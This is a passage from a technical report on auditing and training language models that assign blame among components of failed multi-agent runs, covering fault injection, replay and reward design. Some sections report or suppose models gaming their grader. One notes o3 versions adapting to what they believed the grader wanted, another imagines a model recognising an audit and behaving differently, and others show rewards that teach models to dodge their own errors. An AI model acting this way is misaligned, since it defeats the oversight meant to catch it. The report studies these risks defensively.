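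The main objection is that protecting people from blame weakens accountability. Gurdal and colleagues model this objection with an employer who can't see how carefully an adviser studies an investment. If the adviser's pay doesn't depend on the result, the adviser gains nothing from careful work. In their model, the best contract pays the adviser nothing when the rejected option would have done better, even if the adviser worked hard and was unlucky. The University of Melbourne's summary of the research, *Why Blame?*, calls it a "dismal lesson" that good behavior may sometimes require holding people responsible for things they can't control.

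This is a serious argument for some penalties, but it also explains why penalties are poor evidence of what caused a failure. Gurdal and colleagues cite a finding that shareholders are quicker to remove underperforming chief executives when the whole industry is in decline. Even if that practice made future executives work harder, a model trained on the dismissals would learn to blame executives for industry downturns.

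An organization can separate investigating an accident from deciding who is liable. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents and doesn't decide legal liability. After the Tempe crash, a county prosecutor decided not to charge Uber. This separation doesn't entirely remove the conflict between the two aims, because an operator who fears prosecution still has a reason not to tell investigators everything.

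### Which causes could carry over to a model

The findings on biased records apply most directly to models, because a model can learn from such records without having a motive. The findings on cheap repairs apply when the repairs affect which diagnoses are rewarded. It is less clear what happens when the accused cannot answer. Flight 447's pilots could not explain what they had seen, and a search service can't add an explanation to a log. None of the laboratory experiments described here compared people who could defend themselves with people who couldn't. In the trading firm that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues simulated, letting DeepSeek's agents review their own work added little.

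Protecting a reputation requires a stake in the verdict. A model that assigns blame among other components usually has no such stake, because its reward doesn't fall when it blames the retriever instead of the coder. It does have a stake when it judges its own work, which is why Zhu and colleagues kept such diagnoses out of the reinforcement-learning update. A model can learn to avoid admitting errors without any concept of a reputation. The dictators in the ten-round game may have learned similarly, since they delegated more often while delegation remained profitable.

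Other explanations of human behaviour may not apply to models. People in groups may speak up less because each expects someone else to, but Arslan found no clear sign that language-model agents became more prone to this as more companies shared the supply chain. Anger at an injustice is even less likely to cause a model's verdicts.

A model can learn the effects of these motives from human labels without acquiring the motives. Suppose that a person and an automated component both contribute to a set of failures, and each annotator has a 55% chance of naming the person. If three annotators vote independently, the majority will name the person in 57% of cases. If nothing in the logs predicts the votes, a model trained on the majority labels will name the person by default. A slight human preference, such as the 2.6-point difference in the national study of car crashes, could therefore become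 a fixed rule in unclear cases.

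## How to audit a blame-assigning model

A model that has learned to blame one component in unclear cases can still score well, because the test usually has the same mix of faults and the same labeling habits as the training data. An audit has to change that mix, or change the logs, and record whom the model blames. These six steps do so, roughly in order of cost:

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss |
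|---|---|---|
| 1. Score rules that never read the log | Labels that a model could match without diagnosing anything | Cues that none of the chosen rules use |
| 2. Inject equally many faults into each component | A high score that depends on one component failing most often | Habits that appear only with natural failures |
| 3. Tabulate who gets blamed for whose faults | A component that takes the blame for the others | The reason it does |
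| 4. Swap names and positions but keep the error | Blame that follows a name or a place in the log | Cues that move together with the error |
| 5. Include runs with no fault | A model that always accuses someone | Misdirected blame when a fault exists |
| 6. Correct the accused step and rerun | Accusations that lead to no repair | Innocent steps whose replacement happens to rescue the run |

Developers should also run these steps on the model from before the blame training, to see whether that training caused any bias they find.

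### Starting with complete logs

A model that lacks evidence has to guess, so an audit that uses incomplete logs can mistake those guesses for bias. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the log matters using TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs from three agent systems that records each component's inputs and outputs. They concluded that the Who&When benchmark, which records only agents' outputs, does not give developers enough information to reliably assign blame for at least 21% of its 184 failures.

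They then removed parts of the TraceElephant logs. These are the scores of a model that searched each log with simple tools and knew the right answer to the task:

| What the log contained | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to the components | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The same comparison can help explain a bias. If a model blames the planner too often when it sees only outputs, but not when it sees the full log, it was probably guessing. If it still blames the planner too often with the full log, a learned habit is more likely.

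Auditors also need to score the model by the same rule used to label its training data. TraceElephant blames a checker for missing an error it was supposed to catch. Under the decisive-error rule, the blame goes to the component that made the error. A model trained on decisive-error labels and tested on TraceElephant's would appear to blame retrievers too much for errors a checker should have caught, even though it had only learned a different rule.

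### Simple rules and equal numbers of faults

The gain-over-position score compares a model with always naming one of three fixed positions, but an audit needs rules suited to the system it examines. For the census system, these could be always naming the planner, the last component to act or the component with the most error messages. A short list can leave out the best rule. On part of Who&When, for example, always naming the second step beat all three positions that Naagarajan and Streif used.

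*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an unexpected shortcut in its own data. One of its tests is to identify the capabilities an agent declares but doesn't need. In one of six data sources, the capability the agent needed always came first in the list, so a rule that used only the order found all 510 unneeded capabilities without a false alarm.

Injecting faults lets auditors choose how often each component fails. *AgentTrace* (2026), for example, puts 60% of the bugs in its 550 artificial failures at steps 2 and 3, 30% at steps 4 to 6 and 10% later. If steps 2 and 3 have equally many bugs, a model that always blamed step 2 would be right 30% of the time, even though each run has 8 to 15 steps. Injecting equally many faults into each component, as in Arslan's supply chain, removes this advantage.

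Each component should have both obvious and subtle faults, because equal numbers of faults are not enough if one component's are easier to see. The decisive-error rule doesn't blame the checker for overlooking another agent's mistake, so to create a failure that is the checker's own, the auditors could make it replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The audit should also inject faults the same way everywhere. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes small programs that sit between an agent and whatever it calls, such as a tool, a model or another agent. These programs introduce the fault there, without changing the agent's code, and write its true location to a separate file. Each fault must also be real. For example, if a fault sends a call to the wrong tool, that tool must behave differently from the right one.

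Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for accepting injected faults as evidence:

1. The fault matches a documented kind of failure.
2. No rule based only on how the experimenters built the data can find it easily.
3. Runs with and without the fault are otherwise similar.
4. The labels don't depend on any detector.
5. People confirm that the fault is real.

Their data did not meet this standard. In the first set, the injection left a mark that a simple rule detected every time. The second set avoided that mark, but they could not establish whether it met the first three conditions, and people had not yet validated it. They therefore did not count either set as evidence.

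### Who gets blamed for whose faults

Suppose that developers inject 100 faults into each component of the census system and get these invented results. Each row shows which component was at fault, and the columns show which one the model named:

| At fault | Planner named | Retriever named | Coder named | Checker named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | **95** | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Retriever | 45 | **50** | 3 | 2 |
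| Coder | 30 | 3 | **65** | 2 |
| Checker | 40 | 5 | 5 | **50** |
| *Total* | *210* | *60* | *75* | *55* |

The model is right in 260 of the 400 cases, or 65%. It wrongly blames the planner in 115 of the 300 failures that other components caused. It wrongly blames the retriever and the coder 10 times each and the checker 5 times, so it blames the planner in 82% of its errors.

These errors are much less visible if the planner really does fail most often. If it caused 70% of failures and the others 10% each, the same model would score

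0.7 × 95% + 0.1 × (50% + 65% + 50%) = 83%.

The planner's blame share would be 78%, only 8 points above its fault share of 70%, compared with 27.5 points above in the balanced test. When the model blamed the planner, it would be right 85% of the time instead of 45%. A developer could reasonably think the model was sound, even though it would still blame the planner for 38% of the failures that other components caused.

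The percentages within each row don't depend on how often each component fails, so auditors should report them and can use them to predict the model's accuracy for any other mix of faults. Each row also needs enough cases. The model blames the planner for 45% of the 100 retriever faults, a figure with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, which would grow to about 30 with 10 faults.

It also helps to separate components that passed an error on from those that had nothing to do with it. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake carried through to the final answer. Their method checks at each handoff whether the receiving agent introduced, inherited or repaired an error. Adding the results of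 these checks raised accuracy in naming the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the four sets where they tested this. In the census system, a model that blames the coder for the retriever's wrong figure at least names a component that used the figure. Blaming the planner is harder to excuse, because the planner acts before the retriever and never handles the figure.

The table doesn't show why the model is biased. If the untrained model blamed the planner in 35 of the same 300 cases, training would account for the other 80. Those 80 could still be default guesses, learned from data in which the planner usually failed. Experts could sort the logs by whether the evidence identifies the culprit. Blaming the planner when the evidence clearly points to another component would be the more serious problem.

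### Mutual information

*Mutual information* measures how much the model's answer reveals about the real culprit. Write p(c,n) for the fraction of cases in which component c is at fault and the model names n. Write p(c) for the fraction in which c is at fault and p(n) for the fraction in which the model names n. The mutual information, in bits, is

I = Σ p(c,n) · log₂ [ p(c,n) / ( p(c) · p(n) ) ],

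where the sum covers every pair of c and n. Identifying one of four equally likely culprits takes 2 bits. A model that always names the planner provides 0 bits, because its answer is the same whoever was at fault.

The next table compares that model with the one in the worked example. The third model is right about 65% of each component's faults and spreads its errors evenly:

| Model | Equal faults: accuracy | Equal faults: bits | 70% planner faults: accuracy | 70% planner faults: bits |
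|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the planner | 25% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Worked example | 65% | 0.67 | 83% | 0.46 |
| Even errors | 65% | 0.51 | 65% | 0.32 |

When the planner causes most failures, a model that always blames the planner is more accurate than one whose errors are spread evenly across components, but its answers contain no information about any particular failure. *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful* (Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno, 2014) discusses this *accuracy paradox*, in which a less accurate model can have greater predictive power.

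Arslan's results include a real example of answers that are almost equally accurate but carry different amounts of information. An auditor found the source of a defect in 63.2% of cases from reports by Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and in 63.3% from the raw documents. Its answers carried 0.81 bits of information when it used the reports and 1.06 bits when it used the raw documents.

Mutual information is less useful for detecting a partial bias. In the balanced test, the model that over-blames the planner has higher mutual information than the model whose errors are spread evenly, because it is right 87% of the time when it names another component. Mutual information also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. A model that always swapped the retriever and the coder, but made no other mistakes, would get the full 2 bits with an accuracy of 50%. The measure can expose models that blame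 the same component almost every time, such as Arslan's GPT-4.1 Mini agents, but it can't replace the table showing which component gets blamed for each component's faults.

Small samples inflate the estimated mutual information between the model's blame assignments and the true labels. With 40 cases and four components, a model that guessed at random would appear to provide about 0.16 bits. Auditors can estimate this excess by shuffling the true labels and repeating the calculation.

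### Swapping names and positions

To learn why the model blames the planner, auditors can change one feature of the log at a time. They might swap the names "planner" and "retriever" throughout the log, including in instructions and messages. If the model then blames the component that does the retrieving, now called "planner", its answer depends on the name. If it still blames the component that makes the plan, the name isn't the cause. Giving the components random labels, such as A to D, is a simpler test of whether names matter.

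A component's position in the log is harder to change, because a planner can't sensibly act after the checker. Auditors can add harmless steps at the beginning or end of the log, or swap components that could act in either order, such as two retrievers that look up different years. The error has to stay the same in every version.

Some of a model's answers will change even if the log doesn't. Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failed runs twice, and it chose the same step in only 74% of them. When they reworded the prompt, the figure was 71%. So if 29% of a model's answers changed after a name swap, that would be weak evidence that it relied on names. Auditors should also run the original logs twice and compare how often answers change with and without the swap.

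Auditors should also edit a part of the log that shouldn't affect the model's answer. When Xu and Gao tested whether judges relied on the wording of an error, they paraphrased the faulty step in one version and the preceding step in another. Neither change moved the accuracy of GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 by more than two points. If accuracy had dropped sharply only when the faulty step was paraphrased, that would have suggested the judges relied on its wording.

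### Runs with no fault

An audit that uses only logs with a culprit can't detect a model that always blames something. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested for this with a scripted customer-service agent, using 100 correct runs and 300 with one injected fault. A judge model with 8 billion parameters flagged 297 of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. It named the right step in 222 of the 297, so checking whether it could locate faults in the faulty runs wouldn't have revealed the problem either.

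Mohammadi recommends comparing each faulty run with the correct run from which the experimenters made it:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

For the 8-billion-parameter judge, Δ was about −0.01. Another test used a larger judge that received only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The judge flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but flagged the correct originals just as often, so Δ was zero. When the same model received every step and instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

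A hundred correct runs are too few to show that the judge's false-alarm rate is low. Even if it raises no false alarms on them, the 95% confidence interval for that rate extends to 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.6% and 5% of real runs contained a fault, only 55% of the judge's alarms would be right.

A blame-assigning model is usually given only failed runs, so its audit should also include failures that no component caused, such as those due to ambiguous instructions. The prompt must not assume that a component was at fault, and the model must be able to answer that none was. Auditors should record which component the model blames in these runs too. Since no component caused these failures, the model's answers show which one it blames by default.

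Canale and Soulis tried something similar with models that monitored runs in progress, before the outcome was known. The models could replace one of the agent's actions. In 25 runs that were going to succeed, Claude Haiku 5.5 intervened once and GPT-6 Luna eight times. These interventions did little harm, because the agents usually finished the task anyway. False alarms could do much more harm in a system that retrained or disabled whichever component the model blamed.

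### Correcting the accused step

The earlier steps work best with injected faults. Replay can also test accusations about natural failures, when nobody knows the culprit in advance. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, built a system that treats each accusation as a hypothesis:

1. A language model divides the log into *trials*, each consisting of a plan and the steps that carry it out.
2. For each trial, it names a suspect agent and step and gives a reason.
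3. It writes an edit that should fix the problem, either a new plan or a new instruction to an agent.
4. The agent system returns to that step, applies the edit and continues from there. It does this three times.

Ma and colleagues count an accusation as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed. If fewer succeed, they look at whether the agents followed the edit in at least two reruns. If they did and also made clear progress, the accusation is partly confirmed. If they did without clear progress, it is refuted. Everything else is inconclusive. These are the results for general-assistant tasks, two sets from Who&When and one of easier tasks:

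| Tasks | Edited trials | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On school mathematics problems with a different agent framework, 49% of reruns succeeded.

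In one refuted case, the model had blamed an agent that browses the web for failing to find a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already done. The agent complied, and the run failed again. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to go straight to the bottom of a page, but the browsing agent had no tool for that. After the researchers added the tool and improved how the agent read PDF files, the same method solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

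The edits could change only the coordinating agent's plans and instructions. They could fix a faulty plan directly, but they couldn't give the browsing agent an ability it lacked, so an accusation against that agent would probably remain inconclusive. An audit with this restriction could therefore confirm blame against planners more easily than against other agents. A new plan might also avoid another agent's error, which would make the planner look guilty. To reduce this bias, auditors need to be able to correct every kind of component. They should also correct a second suspect in the same run, because if fixing either one works equally well, the result doesn't single out the first.

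Reruns can also succeed by chance. If each unedited rerun succeeded at the 27.7% rate that Canale and Soulis measured, at least two of three would succeed 19% of the time, which is more often than Ma and colleagues confirmed accusations on the two Who&When sets. But that rate comes from different tasks. On the failed GAIA runs from Who&When, Ma and colleagues tried two methods that give the system feedback at the end of a run, and neither rescued any of 26 failures, so further attempts alone may rarely succeed there.

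Auditors can measure the chance rate by repeating the agent's original action at the accused step. The rate depends on which step is used. Canale and Soulis kept only failures that seldom recovered when restarted at the first irreversible action, with an average success rate of 3.5%, but the same failures recovered far more often when restarted at random steps.

The restored run must also match the original. Shah points out that models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even with random sampling turned off. Shah's tool therefore measures how often a replayed agent repeats its recorded action, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah's paper gives no figure for this. A good match is also not enough by itself. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed runs are fit for later analysis, and does not infer from matching observations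 that a repair would help.

These tests require many reruns. Ma and colleagues ran about 12 for each failure in the GAIA part of Who&When. Testing all 400 accusations in the worked example, with five corrected and five unedited continuations each, would take 4,000 continuations. The agent system must also be able to save and restore its state. Ma and colleagues could not do this with the published Who&When logs, so they had to collect new failures.

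Replay may improve accuracy only slightly. When Chen and colleagues let a model rerun the system to check its suspicions, it named the right step in 73 of the 220 failures, compared with 67 from the full logs alone. The number of correctly named components rose by two. Replay is therefore best kept for accusations that earlier audit steps have made doubtful and a random sample of the rest.

### When injected faults look artificial

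A model could do well on injected faults by recognizing the injection, as the trained models in Xu and Gao's audit may have done. *Aegis* presents evidence that its injected failures resemble real ones. It plots whole logs by meaning, and the two kinds overlap heavily, with a separation score of 0.11 on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means fully separate ones. But logs that are similar overall can still differ in the wording of a single step, and that difference may be enough for a model to recognize the injection.

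Natural faults can also be harder to detect than injected ones. Mohammadi had a language model operate the customer-service agent in 60 runs. A rule checker found faults in 13 of them, and in every case the agent had stopped too early. The judge that checked each step caught 6 of these 13, but it had caught 44 of 50 injected early stops. The sample is small, and the same model operated and judged the agent, but the gap is large enough that an audit should include natural failures.

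### Failures with several culprits

Audits that use natural failures must again deal with contested labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14. The agents had tried several plans, each with its own possible error, in nine of these cases, two agents shared the fault in five, and the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step in seven. Some cases had more than one problem. GPT-5 matched the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Counting all its mismatches as false accusations would make it look much worse than it was.

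When several errors share the fault for a failure, auditors could accept any step that an annotator marked, using labels like those in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They could also test whether the model prefers to blame a particular agent by injecting independent errors into the planner and the retriever in the same run. Neither error is then decisive, so naming either agent is defensible. But if the model almost always names the planner, and does the same when the planner shares the fault with the coder or the checker, it has a preference that single-fault tests might miss. A tendency to name whichever error comes first would produce the same pattern, so auditors should vary the order of the errors where the system allows it.

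### When the model can recognize the audit

A model could use any difference between injected and natural faults to detect that it is being tested. It might then name the faulty component during the audit and go back to blaming the convenient one in ordinary use. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues suggest this is possible, since the later versions of o3 changed their behavior according to what they believed the grader wanted.

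Auditors can make the test harder to recognize by giving test logs the same format and prompt as ordinary logs and submitting them through the same channel. They can also train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. If it succeeds, the model might be able to as well.

The table of blame also allows a check on ordinary cases. Suppose replaying a random sample of real failures shows that the planner causes 70% of them and the other components 10% each. The worked example then implies that the model will name the planner in 78% of ordinary cases. If it names the planner in 90%, the audit has missed something. The model may behave differently when tested, or real faults may be harder to diagnose than injected ones. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, but it needs no labels beyond the replayed sample and can continue for as long as the model is in use.

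## Changing the reward and the labels

An audit can find a bias, but to remove it, developers have to change what they reward in training or what they record in the labels. Most of these changes remove one reason for the model to blame the wrong component but create another.

### Probabilities instead of one name

The default guess arises because a single name can't express doubt. Developers can instead ask the model for a probability for each component and score the answer with a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, the expected score is best when the stated probabilities match the true ones. A common choice is the Brier score. If the model gives component k the probability p_k, and y_k is 1 for the labeled component and 0 for the others, the loss is

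L = Σ (p_k − y_k)².

Suppose that, in logs of a certain kind, component k is the culprit with probability q_k. The expected loss is then

E[L] = (1 − Σ q_k²) + Σ (p_k − q_k)².

The first part depends only on how unclear the logs are, so the model can't change it. The second part is zero only if every p_k equals q_k. With the earlier fault shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the unsettled cases give these losses:

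| Answer | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Honest: 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.70 |
| Equal: 25% each | 0.75 |
| Certain: 100% planner | 1.20 |

If each component's blame share is its average probability, honest answers restore the true shares. The planner gets 20 points from the settled half of the failures and 20 from the unsettled half, for a total of 40%, which matches its share of the faults. But developers have to use the probabilities themselves, because if they always repair the most likely component, 70% of the repairs still go to the planner.

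*Beyond Binary Rewards* asks the model for a single answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the model honestly reports its probability p of being right as q, its average reward is p², which is 0.16 for naming the planner and 0.09 for naming the retriever. The model therefore still names the planner in every unsettled case, but with 40% confidence. If developers weight each accusation by its confidence, the planner's blame share falls from 70% to 40%, and 30% of the blame stays unassigned.

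*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward wrong answers given with almost no confidence. In the census system, if natural logarithms replace the squared difference, naming the planner at 40% confidence earns −0.27 on average, while naming the checker at 10% earns −0.23. The model would score best by blaming the component least likely to be at fault, because it can be surest that this answer is wrong.

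Another reward changes how often the model gives each name. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model draws a name from its own probabilities and earns 1 if the name is right and 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that name. Suppose the planner is at fault in 40% of unsettled logs, but the model gives it 70%. Accusing the planner then earns 0.4 − 0.7 = −0.3 on average, so training lowers that probability. Once the model's probabilities match the true rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, every name earns zero on average and training has no average effect on them. On average, this training moves the probabilities in the same direction as training on the Brier score.

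*SanSi* (2026) tested such a reward on a model that chooses among fixed options. In three repetitions, accuracy stayed within a point of ordinary supervised training, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 0.093 to 0.076. This is a small gain on a different task, and the comparison doesn't include a right-or-wrong reward.

A scoring rule can't correct biased labels, because it rewards the model for accurately reporting the probability that a component is labeled the culprit. It can even teach the model labeling errors that a right-or-wrong reward would not. In the earlier example, the logs are clear and annotators blame the planner for a random third of the retriever's faults. A right-or-wrong reward still favors the truthful answer there. Under the Brier score, the model does best by assigning the planner a third of the blame for each retriever fault, which raises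 the planner's overall share of blame to 50%.

### Equal rewards for every component

Developers can also give larger rewards for correctly blaming components that rarely fail. Suppose the reward for correctly naming a component is 1 divided by its fault share. In an unsettled case, naming the planner, whose fault share is 0.4, earns an average reward of 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, and naming any other component earns the same. Training on equal numbers of failures from each component has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues used this approach to stop their verifiers drifting towards a single verdict.

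The planner is then no longer a convenient guess, but a small error in the estimated fault shares can make another component one. If the checker causes 12% of failures but the estimate is 10%, accusing it earns 1.2 and it becomes the new default.

The weights also distort blame when the log contains some evidence. Suppose a log makes the planner 75% likely to be at fault and the checker 25%. Accusing the planner has an expected reward of 0.75 × 2.5, or about 1.9, while accusing the checker has an expected reward of 0.25 × 10 = 2.5. The model therefore blames the checker, although the planner is three times as likely to be at fault. Developers can avoid this by training a model to give probabilities on balanced failures, then adjusting those probabilities to the real fault shares.

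### Paying the model to say it can't tell

Suppose the model gets a fixed reward, a, for answering that the log doesn't settle which component is at fault. It does best to name a component only if the probability of being right is above a. In the running example, any value of a between 0.40 and 1 removes the default guess. The model names the component at fault in the half of cases that the log settles and abstains in the rest, so it doesn't blame any component merely because the evidence is incomplete.

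A reward for abstaining can also teach a model to abstain too often. Before it was trained to assign blame, the model behind AgenTracer found the labeled step in 5.6% of the runs from Who&When's automatically built systems. With a reward of 0.5 for abstaining, it would have received about nine times as much reward by never naming a step, and it might have learned to abstain before it learned to diagnose. Developers could start with a small reward for abstaining and raise it as accuracy improves.

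Abstention also reduces the blame assigned to components that leave little evidence. If the retriever logs its reasons and an outside search service doesn't, the model will identify the retriever's errors but leave many of the service's unresolved. The retriever will then account for too large a share of the failures the model assigns to a component.

*CARE* (2026) describes a production system that improves customer-service agents from their failures. It allows for uncertainty about the cause of a failure in the labels instead of the reward. Where possible, the system reruns the failure, changing the model, its instructions or its tools one at a time. If that doesn't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown" or records several causes. This is meant to avoid teaching the model to work around a broken tool.

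### Several culprits in one label

Labels that list every contributing component mean the model doesn't have to choose between components that share the fault, but they need a suitable reward. Almost every wrong answer has passed the checker, so annotators who count missing an error as a contribution will list the checker almost every time. If naming any listed component earns full marks, a model that always names the checker will score close to 100%. Scoring the whole list with micro-F1 creates the opposite problem, because a model can score well by naming every component.

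A Brier score for each component avoids both problems. The model assigns each component a probability of having contributed, and the reward compares that probability with a yes-or-no label. Assigning a probability of 1 to a component that did not contribute loses a full point, regardless of the probabilities assigned to the others. Annotators still have to decide which components contributed, so the labels still reflect their habits.

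### Rewarding a successful repair

Under a repair-based reward, the system applies the proposed correction, runs the task again and rewards the model if the new run succeeds. A plausible but false accusation gets no reward unless the correction happens to work, so the model can't gain by convincing an easily persuaded grader.

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this idea to train a critic whose comments guided another model's revisions, and a sandbox tested the revised solutions. *RefCritic* (2025) rewarded a critic both for judging a solution correctly and for comments that led to a successful revision. This critic could find the faulty step in a solution even though no training label had identified one.

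*HPFA* applies a repair reward to blame assignment. The model names a faulty step and describes the mistake, and it earns the reward if a new attempt guided by this diagnosis succeeds. The new attempt doesn't have to resume at the named step, so the model can earn as much for good advice attached to the wrong step as for a correct diagnosis.

The risk is greater when replacing one component rescues most runs. In an invented example, a new plan rescues 70% of runs, whichever agent was at fault, because it can steer the other agents around their mistakes. Correcting the coder rescues 60% of the runs that the coder broke and 10% of the others. Accusing the planner then earns more reward on average than accusing the coder, even when it is clear from the log that the coder was at fault. Ma and colleagues' DoVer, which edits the coordinating agent's plans and instructions, could create this incentive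 if developers used its verdicts as a reward.

Canale and Soulis remove the part of the reward that comes from luck. They subtract the success rate when the agent repeats its original action at the accused step. This control doesn't protect the planner, however. If unchanged reruns succeed 10% of the time, the rewards when the coder is at fault are:

| Reward | Accuse the planner | Accuse the coder |
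|---|---|---|
| Success rate after the repair | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Minus success with the original action | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Minus success when the accused component is innocent | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The last row uses a different control. For each component, developers would inject faults elsewhere, replace that component and measure how often the run succeeds anyway. Subtracting this rate removes the planner's advantage, at least in this example.

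The result of a repair also depends on which agent finishes the run. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) repaired failures of a 7-billion-parameter agent in a text game about household tasks. They chose among possible repairs by rerunning the game, either with the same agent or with a related model twice its size. Repairs chosen with the larger model raised the smaller agent's success rate by 25 points less than repairs chosen with the smaller agent itself. In a separate set of 30 failures, the two models' reruns favored the same step in 32% of cases, about the rate expected by chance with three candidate steps. When the agent's own reruns were split into two halves, the halves agreed in 62% of cases.

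A reward based on a stronger model's reruns could therefore teach a blame-assigner to name steps where only the stronger model benefits from a repair. Labels also go out of date. After one round of training on successful repairs, 73–82% of the steps where the agent had needed a repair no longer needed one. Using the current agent need not take many reruns. In the household game, choosing with three reruns per repair was almost as good as choosing with five.

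In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of many replacements, such as a revised instruction or a different source of knowledge, instead of testing only a replacement for the component that a model blamed. During training, they reran tasks with replacements from a fixed list, alone and in combination, and taught a model to predict how much each would change the chance of success. Only 11% of replacements had any effect alone, but 31% did in combination with others.

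On a new run, the model recommends one replacement, recommends no change, or leaves the case unresolved if no predicted gain is large enough. In tests on 83 failures of a telecoms support agent, it ranked the right item first in 67 cases, and its repairs turned 52 of the failures into successes. Of 31 runs that had succeeded, one failed after the model intervened. This is good evidence that a model can learn to make useful diagnoses from measured repairs. But the model can blame only items on the list, so when the fault is in something without a ready replacement, it has to leave the case unresolved or blame something else.

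### Learning without blame labels

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) trains its method on 103 successful runs of a tool-using agent and no failed ones. A language model reads each run, and its activations represent each step as a list of numbers. A small network learns how these numbers normally change during a successful run. In a failed run, the method blames steps whose numbers are far from the network's predictions.

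On 88 failed runs whose labels allowed several faulty steps, this method had an F1 score of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. But two standard anomaly detectors, which examined each step separately, scored 0.41. Most of the advantage over GPT-5 therefore came from blaming unusual steps rather than from modeling how a run unfolds.

This training avoids annotators' habits and traces of injected errors, but it makes unusual components convenient to blame. A component that rarely acts may look suspicious even when it works correctly, while one that makes the same mistake in successful and failed runs will look normal. The second tendency can also help, because a model trained on successful runs of the simulated trading firm should learn to ignore the firm's faulty data feed. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an anomaly is not necessarily a cause.

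*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) introduces SOAP, a method that learns from failed runs without step labels. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so SOAP finds common patterns in the activations and gives higher suspicion scores to steps that fit them poorly. Later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they build on it, so SOAP passes part of their scores back to the earlier steps that the language model attends to when processing them.

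They compared methods on Who&When, using Qwen3.5-9B for all of them and withholding the right answers to the tasks:

| Method | Learns from | Step found, automatically built systems | Step found, hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP | Failed runs without step labels | 48% | 34% |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | Successful runs | 17% | 10% |
| StepFinder | Failed runs with labeled steps | 16% | 13% |
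| ErrorProbe | No training; prompts only | 40% | 22% |

On the automatically built systems, SOAP also does much better than always naming the second step. Passing suspicion backwards added 8 points to its score on those systems but only 1 point on the hand-built ones.

The researchers used labels on a fifth of the runs to choose SOAP's settings, so some labeling habits could still influence it. They also had only 29 hand-built runs for each test. A component that fails in the same way in most runs could also go undetected, because its mistake would become one of the common patterns.

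### One verdict from opposing roles

ReTAS, the training method from Li and colleagues, targets verdicts that change when a model judges its own work instead of another agent's. GPT-5.1 first wrote examples from two starting points, a defensive agent and a critical reviewer. Each example states an initial view, challenges it with the evidence and reaches a verdict, and both versions of a case must reach the same one. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

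R = R₁ + 2R₂ + 4R₃.

R₁ rewards the required format, R₂ rewards a verdict that matches the label, and R₃ rewards the right answer to the original task. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the trained model's verdicts were right in 71.2% of cases. Its verdicts changed with the role in 12.4% of cases, compared with 18.1% for the most consistent of three larger untrained models.

The table shows what each stage of training contributed. *Role bias* is the percentage of cases in which the model blamed an outside cause when playing the agent but blamed the agent when playing the reviewer:

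| Model | FinQA accuracy | FinQA role bias | Database accuracy | Database role bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted in both roles | 50.0% | 22.7% | 35.4% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the examples | 67.7% | 12.4% | 61.2% | 10.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without R₂ | 65.5% | 16.8% | 56.3% | 27.2% |
| Full ReTAS | 71.2% | 5.4% | 61.4% | 10.2% |

Reinforcement learning without the reward for correct verdicts left the model more biased than fine-tuning alone. On the database task, role bias more than doubled. A reward for finishing the task can therefore change whom a model blames even if it does not directly reward blame. This comes close to the comparison needed to show scapegoating, but it measures how much blame depends on a role, not the gap between share of blame and share of fault.

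In the database test set, 672 of the 1,034 cases are labeled "correct", so if the accuracy figure covers every case, a model that labeled every case "correct" would score 65%, higher than ReTAS's 61.4%. The FinQA result is more convincing because the most common label in that test set covers only 42% of cases.

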